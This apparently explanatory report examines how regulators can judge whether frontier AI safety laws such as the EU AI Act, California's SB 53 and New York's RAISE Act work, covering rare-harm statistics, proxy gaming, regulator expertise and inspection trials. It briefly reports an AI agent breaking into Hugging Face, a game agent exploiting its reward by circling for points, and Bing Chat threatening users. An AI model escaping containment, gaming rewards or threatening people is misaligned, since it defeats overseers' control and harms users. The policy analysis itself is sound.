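# How AI regulators can tell whether their safety rules work, and the technical expertise they need

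## Who regulates frontier AI and what it means for a rule to work

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and to the companies that develop them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Since 2025, the European Union and several American states have put legal duties on these companies. The duties concern the severe risks that a model helps someone make a biological weapon, that it carries out cyberattacks, or that its developer loses control of it. Companies must assess these risks, explain how they limit them and report serious incidents to a public body.

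Lawmakers adopted these duties to make disasters less likely, but regulators have no agreed way to tell whether they do. The worst harms are rare, the companies are few and the models change every few months, so the usual method of comparing accidents before and after a rule takes effect reveals little. Governments have faced this problem for decades in regulating aircraft, reactors, medicines, cars and oil rigs, and researchers have measured what some of those rules achieved. How much of that experience applies to AI depends on what it means for a rule to work, and on whether the regulator has enough technical knowledge to use the findings.

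### Regulators and institutes

A regulator is a public body with legal power to enforce rules. The regulator with the widest powers over frontier AI is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Those rules took effect in August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to investigate breaches, order corrections and impose fines only on 2 August 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

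The AI Office can now request technical documentation, run its own evaluations and demand corrective steps, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes how these powers can be used in stages. The Office starts by requesting documents under Article 91 of the Act, as it first did in late August 2026. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 allows it to conduct a model evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do and what a determined user can make it do.

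In July 2026 a package of amendments widened the Office's remit (text in Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). With some exceptions, the Office now also supervises AI systems whose provider developed the underlying model, such as a company's chatbot built on its own model. For those systems, its officials may enter premises, copy records and question staff. The amendments also include a first example of delegation, which means letting companies or private bodies carry out checks that the regulator would otherwise make. Where such a system needs a third-party check before sale, the Commission must hand the testing to accredited outside organisations, and the developer pays them. The amendments promise the Office "adequate resources" but give no figure. The Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*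 (Stan, 2026).

California's law is much lighter. SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and places heavier duties on those with yearly revenues above $500 million. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) divides the work among three state bodies. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of risk assessments, the Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions, and only the Attorney General may sue for penalties, up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company subject to the heavier duties. The statute does not give state officials the power to inspect a developer, test its model or take the model off the market.

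New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A law-firm alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), describes a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services with power to make rules, something California did not create. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the state's Attorney General will share enforcement. According to the bill-tracking service BillTrack50, penalties rise from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones, and large developers pay fees that cover the office's costs. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that New York and California require identical frameworks and transparency reports. Illinois's law, SB 315, goes further than California's by requiring independent audits.

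The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, are two of the best-known public bodies in the field. Both are AI institutes, not regulators, because they test and study models but cannot enforce rules. Developers give them access to models before release voluntarily, and neither institute can compel a developer to provide access or act on a finding. In California, the Attorney General can take a developer to court, but no office has a right to test the model in dispute. The AI Office has the legal power both to enforce rules and to test models, though how well it can test them depends on whom it employs.

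### From legal text to harm avoided

When a safety rule works, it does so in five steps. Legislators write the rule, and companies produce documents in response. The companies then change what they do, for example by running tests they would have skipped or holding back a model they would have released. These changes lower the risk, meaning the probability of serious harm and its likely size. Over enough years, lower risk leads to less harm.

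Most of what governments publish about their own rules comes from the early part of this chain. An output measure counts what the regulator or the company did, such as inspections made or documents filed. Outputs are easy to count and nearly always available. An outcome measure tracks the harm or risk that the rule is meant to reduce, such as deaths per billion kilometres for a road-safety rule. Where nobody can measure the outcome directly, people use a proxy, something measurable that stands in for it. For example, the hours a skilled tester needs to get weapon-making instructions out of a model could serve as a proxy for the risk that a malicious user will succeed. Whether it is a good proxy depends on how closely the tester resembles the malicious user.

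None of these measures shows the effect of a rule by itself. Measuring that effect requires a comparison with what would have happened without the rule, which nobody can observe. In July 2026 an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models, days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. European duties had applied for almost a year by then, but the Commission could not yet fine companies for breaching them. Earlier enforcement might have led OpenAI to contain its agents better, or the agents might have got out under any rule then on the books. The break-in alone cannot show which is true, because it doesn't reveal what would have happened under earlier enforcement.

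### One duty at each link

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework, a document on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. In Europe, a voluntary code of practice contains a similar commitment, and companies can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Soares lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. California's version is easier to follow through the chain because the whole duty is in one statute.

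The legal text lists ten headings that the framework must cover, including the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the measures the developer then takes, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The text can be measured by its coverage, meaning how many of the companies able to cause the harm fall under it and how much it requires of them. It can fall short on either count. The California Legislature conceded in its findings that smaller companies, or those behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk. The heavier duties would not apply to some of these companies. According to a committee analysis in the California State Assembly, the bill also sets no particular standards for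 the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore presumably meet the duty on outside assessors by writing that it uses none.

Company documents are the easiest link to check. Anyone with a checklist can quickly see whether a developer published a framework, whether it addresses all ten headings, and whether a transparency report accompanied each new model. But a framework can address every heading without committing the developer to anything an outsider could test, and the law lets developers redact passages to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. A larger gap is that a developer may change its framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. No clause prevents the new version from being weaker than the old one, so a developer that weakens its framework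 and then follows the weaker version still complies with the law.

It is harder to see how a developer behaves, including whether it ran its assessments when the framework required them, what it found, and whether any finding delayed a release or led to another safeguard (a measure that stops a model from being misused or from causing harm). The company holds the records that would show this. California learns of them from summaries that the company writes, from employees who come forward, or in a lawsuit. European campaigners have the same worry about a much stronger law. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), three organisations that want stricter enforcement argued in a November 2026 open letter to EU leaders that the law's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the capacity to verify claims about computing use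 and test results.

Even perfect records of what developers do would not show what they would have done without a rule. The major developers wrote and published frameworks before any law required it. The California Legislature acknowledged this when it passed SB 53, but complained that the reporting was uneven. If an official finds in 2027 that every large developer tests for biological risk, that alone won't show that the law caused all of the testing, because some developers were already doing it in 2025.

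A regulator has to judge the level of risk from proxies, such as what the model can do in tests, how long its safeguards hold out against a skilled attacker, and how many known weaknesses the developer has left open. A company can do everything it promised without reducing the risk. Its framework may address the wrong danger. A safeguard may stop curious users but not determined attackers, or it may stop the attackers too, who then switch to a competitor's model. Risk can also rise while a rule is working, because each generation of models is more capable than the last and the rule only slows the increase in risk. A regulator that compared this year's risk with last year's would then wrongly conclude that the rule had failed.

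The last link is the harm itself. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Most years will have no such incidents with or without the law, so several years without one could be due to a good rule or to luck.

A regulator needs more expertise to judge a developer's conduct than to check its documents, and more still to assess the level of risk. A competent clerk can check whether a document exists and covers ten headings. Judging conduct takes someone who can read a test log and notice which tests are missing. To assess risk, the regulator needs staff who could have done the developer's safety testing themselves, as well as access to the model and the computing power to run it. Otherwise, it must take the word of someone who has these resources. An agency without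 such staff will tend to report on documents because those are what it can understand.

### Four questions and five criteria

When people say that a rule works, they may mean any of four things: that companies obey it, that it changes what they do, that it reduces risk, or that it is worth its cost. A rule can meet one of these standards without meeting the next. A developer that already had a good framework in 2024 and has kept to it since obeys SB 53 without having changed anything. Another might change a great deal without reducing risk, for instance by moving its best safety engineers from testing models to writing reports about them. A rule may reduce risk and still cost more than the reduction is worth, counting company staff, the regulator's budget and the delay to useful products. A rule can also change what a company does even if the company breaks it, as when a company publishes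 its framework two months late but tests for cyberattack capability for the first time because of that framework.

Regulators' legal powers are best suited to answering the first question, whether companies comply. Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, as Mondaq describes it, the AI Office may demand the information needed to demonstrate compliance with the Act. Anything it learns from that information about the Act's effects is incidental.

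The European Commission's Better Regulation Guidelines set out five standard criteria for judging laws after they take effect.

- Effectiveness: how far the law has achieved its objectives, and how much of the change is due to the law.
- Efficiency: whether the costs are in proportion to the benefits.
- Relevance: whether the objectives still match current needs and problems.
- Coherence: whether the law fits together internally and with other laws.
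- EU added value: what the law achieves beyond what member states could have done separately.

Effectiveness covers the second and third of the four questions, and efficiency the fourth. Coherence already matters for AI, since the Commission used a different law, the Digital Services Act, to open an investigation in January 2026 into sexualised images made with X's Grok tool. Effectiveness needs careful interpretation because it measures a law against the law's own objectives. SB 53 states its aim as creating more transparency and adds that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". The law could fully achieve that aim without changing the probability of a catastrophe.

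### What the laws require governments to review

Both the AI Act and SB 53 contain review clauses. The main one in the AI Act is Article 112, which the 2026 Omnibus did not amend, although it changed Articles 111 and 113. According to the European Commission's *Article 112* page, the Commission must consider once a year whether to amend the lists of high-risk uses and prohibited practices. By 2 August 2028 it must report on the system of supervision and on whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources. It must evaluate the Act as a whole by 2 August 2029, including whether the EU needs a separate AI agency, and assess enforcement by 2 August 2031.

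The article also requires the 2028 report on supervision to pay particular attention to four items: the money, equipment and staff of national authorities; the fines that member states have imposed; the technical standards that support the Act; and the number of companies entering the market, with a separate count of small ones. The first three describe how regulation is carried out, and the fourth bears on its cost to business. An official could report on all four without learning whether any AI model had become safer. Article 112 requires an evaluation of "impact and effectiveness" only for voluntary codes of conduct for AI systems that are not high-risk. It also requires the AI Office to develop an objective method for evaluating risk levels, to be used in deciding which systems belong on the Act's lists of high-risk uses, prohibited practices and transparency duties, but frontier models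 come under a different chapter.

The Omnibus did rewrite Article 56(6), the clause most closely related to frontier safety. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, must regularly evaluate whether participants in the codes of practice are achieving the codes' objectives, and the Commission must publish its view on whether the codes are adequate. Because the clause sets no deadline and doesn't specify what to measure, the evaluation could equally be a real study of what safety frameworks accomplish or a short statement that the signatories have submitted their documents.

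The Omnibus also reduced the evidence available for the first reports, which are due by 2 August 2028. It postponed the rules for most high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and for those built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. The Commission will therefore have eight months of experience with the first group to draw on and none with the second. It will have more for general-purpose models, with two years of enforcement, but Article 112 does not require anyone to record how developers behaved before August 2026. Without that record, a comparison in 2028 will rely on whatever the companies published at the time.

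Legislators have already amended the Act without waiting for the evaluations. They justified the delays in the Omnibus by citing late technical standards, late national preparations and a compliance burden "heavier than expected". This is policy learning, which means changing a rule because of evidence about its effects, but the evidence concerned cost. The same package banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, objected in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that legislators had rushed these bans through the wrong process when Article 112 already provided a proper one. EDRi has a point about procedure, since the yearly assessment is meant for reviewing the list of prohibitions. Legislators could answer that the harm was visible and spreading, and that the assessment leads only to findings, so somebody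 would still have to propose a law.

California's review is narrower and more frequent. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must weigh thresholds in federal and international rules, the views of industry and academics, whether a company can tell in advance that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. The state's register of agency reports, State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed no reports filed as of August 2026. In the Commission's terms this is a review of relevance. It could correct the coverage failure at the first link, and it is sensible to consider outside verification, because a threshold that only the developer can check is hard to enforce.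 The Department does not have to ask whether frameworks have changed what developers do. Two further yearly reports, starting in 2027, will contain anonymised information on safety incidents and employee disclosures, but the statute does not require an assessment of whether the law affected the numbers.

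## Theory: rare harms, gamed measures and regulators who depend on industry

California's yearly incident reports may contain no catastrophes. Simple probability shows that neither a quiet year nor a disaster would prove much about whether SB 53 works, though officials defending the law might be tempted to cite the first and its critics the second.

### What a quiet period proves

Suppose a disaster happens on average once in 10 years without a rule, and an effective rule would cut this to once in 20. The usual model for rare accidents is the Poisson distribution, which assumes that accidents happen independently and at a constant average rate. If the rate is λ per year, the probability of no accident in t years is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. Over five years, the probability of no disaster is 0.61 (e^(−0.5)) if the rule does nothing and 0.78 (e^(−0.25)) if it works.

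Five quiet years are therefore likely whether or not the rule works. They are only 1.28 times as probable if it works (the likelihood ratio, 0.78 divided by 0.61). Someone who began by thinking it equally likely that the rule works or does nothing should now put the chance that it works at 56%. If there had been a disaster in those five years, they should have put it at 36%, which would not settle the question either.

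The ratio grows as e^(0.05t) in years without a disaster, so it takes about 60 such years to reach 20 to 1 in favour of the rule. But even an effective rule allows a disaster every 20 years on average, so the chance of 60 years without one is only 5%, and each disaster halves the ratio. With disasters included, the evidence would take almost 200 years on average to reach 20 to 1.

People who run dangerous systems often trust a good record more than this arithmetic justifies. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth in 1986. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) counts those successes among the reasons engineers neglected safety warnings. Yet a shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of exploding on each flight would still survive nine flights 39% of the time.

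A regulator can learn faster by counting near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Suppose near misses are 100 times as frequent as disasters and the rule reduces both in the same proportion. Officials would then expect 10 near misses a year if the rule does nothing and 5 if it works. After t years and n near misses, the likelihood ratio in favour of the rule is e^(5t) divided by 2^n. Ten near misses in two years, the number expected if the rule works, give a ratio of about 21 to 1. Two years of counts are therefore enough on average, a hundredth of the time that disasters alone would take. But an effective rule would still produce 13 or more near misses in two years about one time in five, and the ratio would then be below 3 to 1.

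All of this assumes that near misses and disasters fall in proportion, which can fail to hold. Most near misses might come from careless staff and badly configured tests, while the disaster comes from a determined attacker. A rule that improved routine checks could then halve the near misses without making a disaster any less likely. Near misses can also rise while disasters become less likely, because a safeguard that stops attacks at the last moment turns would-be disasters into near misses.

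Changes in how often companies report near misses can also distort the count. If companies reported 40% of their near misses before the rule and 80% afterwards, a rule that halved the true number would leave the reported number unchanged. If the rule instead made companies afraid to report, the reported number would fall without any gain in safety, a problem that aviation's reporting systems also face. To test the assumption that near misses and disasters share causes, an official has to work out what caused each near miss and whether a disaster could start the same way. That requires engineers who can reconstruct events from a developer's logs.

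### When use grows faster than safety improves

The Poisson calculation also assumes that the amount of activity stays constant, which describes AI poorly. Suppose people use a company's models a billion times in one year and 10 serious incidents result. A rule then halves the rate of incidents per use while use triples. The company now has 15 incidents instead of the 30 it would have had without the rule, but a newspaper could accurately report that incidents had risen 50% since the rule took effect.

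Growth of this kind distorts a careful calculation more than a casual one. In the near-miss example, if use tripled, officials would see about 30 near misses in two years instead of 10. If they forgot to adjust for use, the formula would give odds of almost 50,000 to 1 against the rule having worked, even though it had halved the risk of each use. Collecting more data without that adjustment would make them more confident in the wrong answer.

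Dividing incidents by use solves part of the problem, but the regulator needs usage figures from developers and has to decide what counts as a use. Answering one question and working unsupervised for a day on a company's network could each count as one use, but the second gives a model far more opportunity to cause harm. A lower rate per use also does not mean that the public is safer than before. In the example, the rule worked, preventing 15 incidents, but it was not enough to stop the total from rising by five from the previous year.

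### Proxies that stop working

Because disasters are too rare to count and near misses are hard to interpret, regulators rely on proxies such as test results. A proxy can be accurate for years and then fail because people start to aim at it. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. The philosophy paper *Against Proxy* gives the common wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

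An earlier example was the number of hours a skilled tester needs to get past a model's safeguards. While no rule depends on that number, a high one probably means that the safeguards are strong. But if a law requires at least 40 hours, the easiest way for a developer to comply may be to train the model to refuse the particular techniques that testers are known to use. The hours would go up, but an attacker with a different technique would get past the safeguards as quickly as before. This can happen without any cheating if the developer works only on what the regulator measures.

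In *AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser et al. (2026) argue that this pressure is already strong, because AI companies organise whole development pipelines around the public tests and safety audits on which they compete. The usual response is to replace a test that has become unreliable with a better one. They accept that this helps, but object that it treats each failure as a local technical fault when the whole system keeps producing them. A regulator that accepted this argument would look for signs that a test was becoming unreliable before it failed. It could, for instance, keep some tests secret and compare the results with those on published tests of equal difficulty. Much better results on the published tests would suggest that the developer had fitted its model to them. The regulator would need staff who can write such tests, or a trusted institute that can.

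Proxies can also fail when nobody is gaming them. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, uses the term "governance misspecification" for a legal rule that relies unsuccessfully on proxy terms or metrics. The name comes from AI research. In 2016 OpenAI researchers trained an AI agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming it would collect them by finishing the race quickly. The agent learned to score more by circling in one place, hitting the same bonuses repeatedly and crashing into other boats.

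Legislators, like the researchers, have a purpose that they may not be able to state exactly. They write a text that stands in for that purpose, and its effects depend on how officials and courts apply it. A rule is misspecified when those effects do not serve the purpose. It may be overinclusive, covering conduct that the purpose gives no reason to restrict, or underinclusive, missing conduct that it should cover. Some mismatch is worth accepting. A 55 mph speed limit penalises some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving, but drivers and police can apply it far more easily than an instruction to drive safely.

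New technology can turn a tolerable mismatch between a rule and its purpose into a serious one. In 1992 the US Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to regulate digital copying of music. It wrote the Act with the digital audio tape recorder in mind, expecting every home to have one. The Act was obsolete within six years, because its definitions left out recordings stored on computer hard drives. When the music industry sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court found that the Act did not cover the player.

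American export controls on supercomputers failed more slowly. To keep other countries from using powerful machines to design missiles and nuclear weapons, the government restricted computers above 195 million theoretical operations per second in 1991. Commercial machines soon passed that level, and by the end of 2000 the government had raised the limit to 85 billion. By then buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. A computer's theoretical speed now had little to do with the danger, but controls based on it remained in force until 2006.

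California's SB 53 also defines the AI models it covers by computing power, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. The Institute for Law & AI examined the same threshold in a US executive order that has since been rescinded. It expected that unremarkable models would eventually exceed any such limit as computing gets cheaper, and that dangerous models might eventually fall below it as training methods get more efficient. Between 2017 and 2021, the cost of training a basic image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from $1,000 to $5.

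*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends using technical proxies sparingly and aiming rules at uses of AI and their impact. Casper and colleagues accept that computing power is a poor proxy for risk, but argue that it may be the only workable one until governments have agencies that can evaluate AI systems well. They add that errors do little harm when the threshold only triggers registration, since the worst result is some unnecessary paperwork. That seems right for companies that the rule covers by mistake, but the regulator may never hear about a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

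The Institute advises stating a rule's purpose in its text, regularly reviewing whether the proxy still serves that purpose, and updating quickly. California's yearly review of SB 53's definitions fits this advice. The Institute concedes that agencies often treat required reviews as a formality. Its example of a fast update is US export controls on chips for training AI. The Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia designed modified versions that complied, and the Department moved to ban those in October 2023. A year is quick for rulemaking, but frontier developers can release several generations of models in that time.

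### Why officials acquire expertise

Every remedy so far needs officials who understand the technology well enough to notice when a measure has stopped working. Governments cannot get these officials just by creating posts. *Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007) presents a mathematical model of when officials will make the effort to become experts.

The model has two players, a legislature and an official, and two periods. In each period the legislature decides how much discretion to give the official, meaning how far the official may move policy from a default. The right policy depends on facts that neither knows at first, but the official can learn them by spending their own time and effort. Officials are either "zealots", who care about policy and want something a little different from what the legislature wants, or "slackers", who care only about pay. The legislature cannot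 tell which type it has hired. After the first period the official may stay or leave for a job that pays more.

An example with invented numbers shows why discretion and knowledge are useful only together. Suppose the right safety rule is equally likely to be five notches stricter than the default, at the default or five notches looser, and the official wants it one notch stricter than the legislature does.

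| | No discretion | Wide discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Official who does not know the facts | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Official who knows the facts | 3.3 | 1.0 |

*Average distance, in notches, between the rule and what the legislature wants.*

If the official has no discretion, the rule stays at the default whatever the official knows, so learning is wasted effort. If the official has discretion but no expertise, the result is slightly worse, because the official shifts the rule by one notch without correcting anything. The rule comes close to the right level only when the official has both expertise and discretion, and even then the legislature has to accept the official's extra notch.

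Gailmard and Patty prove that only two outcomes are stable. In the first, "clerkship", the legislature grants no discretion, nobody learns anything and everybody leaves after the first period. In the second, "politicized competence", zealots become experts and stay despite the lower pay, because the legislature rewards expertise with more influence over policy. Slackers never invest in expertise because they don't care about influence. Neither outcome produces the traditional ideal of a civil service, a corps of neutral experts who carry out the legislature's wishes exactly.

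Officials will also put more effort into becoming experts if they are more likely to keep their posts, since they will have longer to use what they learn. Expertise is useful only when the right policy is uncertain. If the right policy were obvious, the legislature would have no reason to give officials discretion, and they would have no reason to study.

Gailmard and Patty assume that the legislature cannot reward or punish officials for results, which is true of AI regulation where disasters are as rare as in the Poisson example. By their reasoning, California's officials have little reason to learn how AI models work, since they have no power to inspect or test them. Expertise is worth more to the staff of the European AI Office, who can choose whom to investigate and how. Nobody has tested these predictions on AI regulators.

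Gailmard and Patty's theory fits AI regulators less well on pay. It concerns expertise that is worth more inside government than outside, such as knowledge of an agency's records and procedures. They note that the labour market already rewards portable skills, and that their results hold only if expertise does not raise outside pay so much that slackers want it too. Developers want to hire people who can test frontier models, so people with no interest in public policy might join a regulator, train at public expense and leave. The theory still applies if only part of the expertise is specific to government, and some of it surely is, such as knowing how a particular developer's past reports compare with what happened later. In a later model by Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016), the best rules on pay and promotion differ greatly between agencies whose expertise has private value and agencies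 whose expertise does not, so an ordinary ministry's career structure could be wrong for an AI regulator.

### When the companies supply the information

In Gailmard and Patty's model, officials who make the effort learn the truth, but real regulators get much of their information from the companies they regulate. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, describes how this can give the companies control even when officials are honest and determined to resist. She examines rulemaking in the United States, chiefly the Environmental Protection Agency's rules on pollution and toxic substances.

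The older theory of regulatory capture depends on winning officials over, for example by promising them jobs later. Wagner's "information capture" depends instead on the volume and complexity of the information that participants submit. When an American agency writes a rule, the law requires it to consider everything that participants submit and sets no limit on how much they may submit. Wagner calls this lack of a limit "filter failure". Courts, by contrast, limit the length of briefs, so lawyers have to condense their case.

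The process then reinforces itself. A company with many engineers and lawyers sends letters, technical comments, follow-up memoranda and petitions, and the agency has to work through them all. Groups that represent the public must read the same material to take part. As it becomes longer and more technical, their costs rise and they find it harder to explain to donors why the issue matters, so they drop out. The agency then has a one-sided record and faces threats of lawsuits mostly from industry. Officials may reject many of the industry's points and still concede some, if only to finish the rule. This can happen without companies intending it, because each has its own reasons to submit too much rather than too little.

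Wagner's account is about writing rules, but the frontier AI laws raise the same problem later, when companies show how they comply. If the AI Office requested documents from six developers and each sent 5,000 pages, one person reading 30 pages an hour would need 1,000 hours, about half a working year, to read them before checking any claims. The most important pages might be a table of failed tests in an appendix. Wagner also includes secrecy among the things that make information harder to obtain, and a developer can combine secrecy with excess by disclosing a lot about its procedures and very little about its results.

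There is something to say for the companies. They know more than anyone else about their own models, and a regulator that shut them out would make more mistakes of the kind Congress made with tape recorders. Some technical detail is long because the subject is complicated. Wagner admits that it is difficult to say where useful information ends and excess begins, and expects agencies to find the balance by experiment. She proposes several remedies:

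- courts could defer more to an agency when a balanced range of groups has taken part;
- officials could develop a first version of a rule away from lobbying and the threat of litigation;
- agencies could set companies against one another, so that each has a reason to expose the weak points in its rivals' case.

The last might suit frontier AI, where a few developers understand one another's methods better than any official does. But those developers also share an interest in lighter rules. Expert staff also act as a filter, because people who have run safety tests know which pages to read first.

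### How much evidence a rule needs

If evidence about rare harms comes slowly and companies control much of it, legislators have to decide how much evidence to require before they act. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, published in 2024 by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, argued that policymakers who want "highly committal" measures should first show that the risks meet a high evidentiary standard. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had reasoned similarly when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill than SB 53, and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

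Critics sometimes underrate the case for this position. A strong measure, such as a ban on releasing a class of models, has immediate drawbacks, while its benefits depend on a forecast. If the forecast is wrong, the measure can protect nobody and still be hard to repeal, as the supercomputer controls were. The forecast must also concern marginal risk, which is the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with existing tools. The 2024 article made research on marginal risk one of its four milestones. The underlying rates are also unknown, and the Poisson example's rate of one disaster every 10 years was invented. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their book *AI Snake Oil* that no past data exist to calibrate such estimates for artificial general intelligence.

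Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is a biased sample and that waiting will not correct it. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening some users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the product but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are hard to measure in a laboratory, and harms without precedent leave no record. Lawyers also warn companies that an engineer's written note about a danger may later help the other side in court, which gives companies a reason not to look too closely. A rule that makes every developer document its risks removes the legal advantage of not writing them down.

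They distinguish mainly between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which governs how developers go about it. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They argue that ignorance can be a reason to postpone substantive rules but is a reason to introduce process rules now. They list 15 process goals, including registration of models, risk assessments by outsiders, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025 they found that the European Union fully met nine of these and the United States only one, having an AI institute. SB 53, which passed later that year, introduced several of the others in California.

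Casper and colleagues also anticipate two objections. One is that 15 requirements would burden developers, and they answer that the leading companies have already promised to do the most expensive things on the list. The other is that the information will lead to stricter rules later, and they answer that it would do so only by persuading people. Wagner's theory suggests a harder objection. Most of the 15 goals produce documents, which become evidence only when someone able to judge them reads them. Casper and colleagues rely on courts and public scrutiny to keep the documents accurate, but a judge or journalist would have as much trouble with 5,000 technical pages as an untrained official. Their list does start with government institutes that research risks and evaluate systems, and without these the other 14 goals might mainly produce documents that no qualified person reads.

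*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025) shows how much the two sides have in common. Newsom requested it in the month of his veto, and Bommasani was one of its two lead writers. The report takes no position on any particular bill. It counts modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and the history of other industries as evidence, as well as harms that have already happened. Because current evidence is limited, it also recommends "evidence-generating policy", with instruments that overlap heavily with Casper and colleagues' list: publication requirements for developers, third-party evaluations, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harmful events.

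The International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes the problem as an "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence. The report surveys the science without recommending particular laws.

Both sides support rules that produce information, and the 2024 article itself called for incident reporting, evaluation and monitoring. They disagree about when a government may go further and restrict what developers build or release, and neither has said what evidence would be enough. If only observed disasters counted, gathering enough evidence would take decades, and the California report's broad definition of evidence implies that other evidence could be enough. A legislature could narrow the disagreement by deciding in advance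 which test result or rate of near misses would trigger a restriction. The 2024 article proposes something similar in its fourth milestone, a blueprint that matches policy responses to different conditions, though Casper and colleagues call the milestones too vague to work with. Developers would also try to avoid setting off the trigger, so the regulator would need to keep checking that it still measured the danger.

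## Randomized trials of inspections and audits

Workplace injuries and factory pollution are common enough to count, so researchers can learn about enforcement from them much faster than from AI disasters. Their best tool is a randomized trial, in which a lottery decides who gets an extra inspection or a different kind of auditor. The two groups start out alike on average, so a large difference later is probably due to the inspection or the auditor.

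Unless regulators randomly choose which workplaces to inspect, even an effective inspection can look harmful. Inspectors often go where there has been an accident or a complaint, so the workplaces they visit have more injuries than the ones they don't. Comparing a workplace with its own past can make inspections look more effective than they are, because injuries usually fall after an unusually bad year whether or not anyone visits.

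### Safety inspections in American workplaces

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, picked some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that the agency had not chosen, matching each pair by industry and region.

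The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims rather than from the logs that companies must keep. Inspectors often find those logs incomplete and make companies improve them, so an inspection can raise the recorded number of injuries while the real number stays the same. In an extreme case that Levine (2012) described in testimony to Congress about the study, reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled in the late 1980s after the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor records.

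Injuries fell 9.4% at the inspected firms relative to the comparison firms, and the cost of injury claims fell 26%. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers examined. They found no sign that inspections put firms out of business or reduced employment. The data on sales were compatible with anything from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%, which is too imprecise to be very reassuring.

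The study was also less random than its title suggests. The US Department of Labor noted in a review that the researchers did not know which firms were on the list from which Cal/OSHA had drawn its names, so they could not compare the selected firms with the rest of the list and instead built a comparison group by matching. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected firms they visited. The Department therefore classed the study as nonexperimental and rated its evidence as moderate, though it accepted that the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

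The same three researchers later studied a true lottery that OSHA had used between 2001 and 2010 to choose which of the most hazardous American workplaces outside construction to inspect. The sample had 13,251 workplaces. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy that funded the work, reports that being selected reduced injuries involving days away from work by 3% over four years. For the workplaces that inspectors actually visited, the reduction was 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, so if the estimate is right, the agency spent roughly $4,250 to prevent each such injury.

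The estimate has a p-value of 0.07, which means that if inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large 7% of the time. Researchers usually want that figure below 5%. Inspections probably make dangerous workplaces somewhat safer, but the researchers could only just detect the effect, even with more than 13,000 workplaces and a common outcome.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

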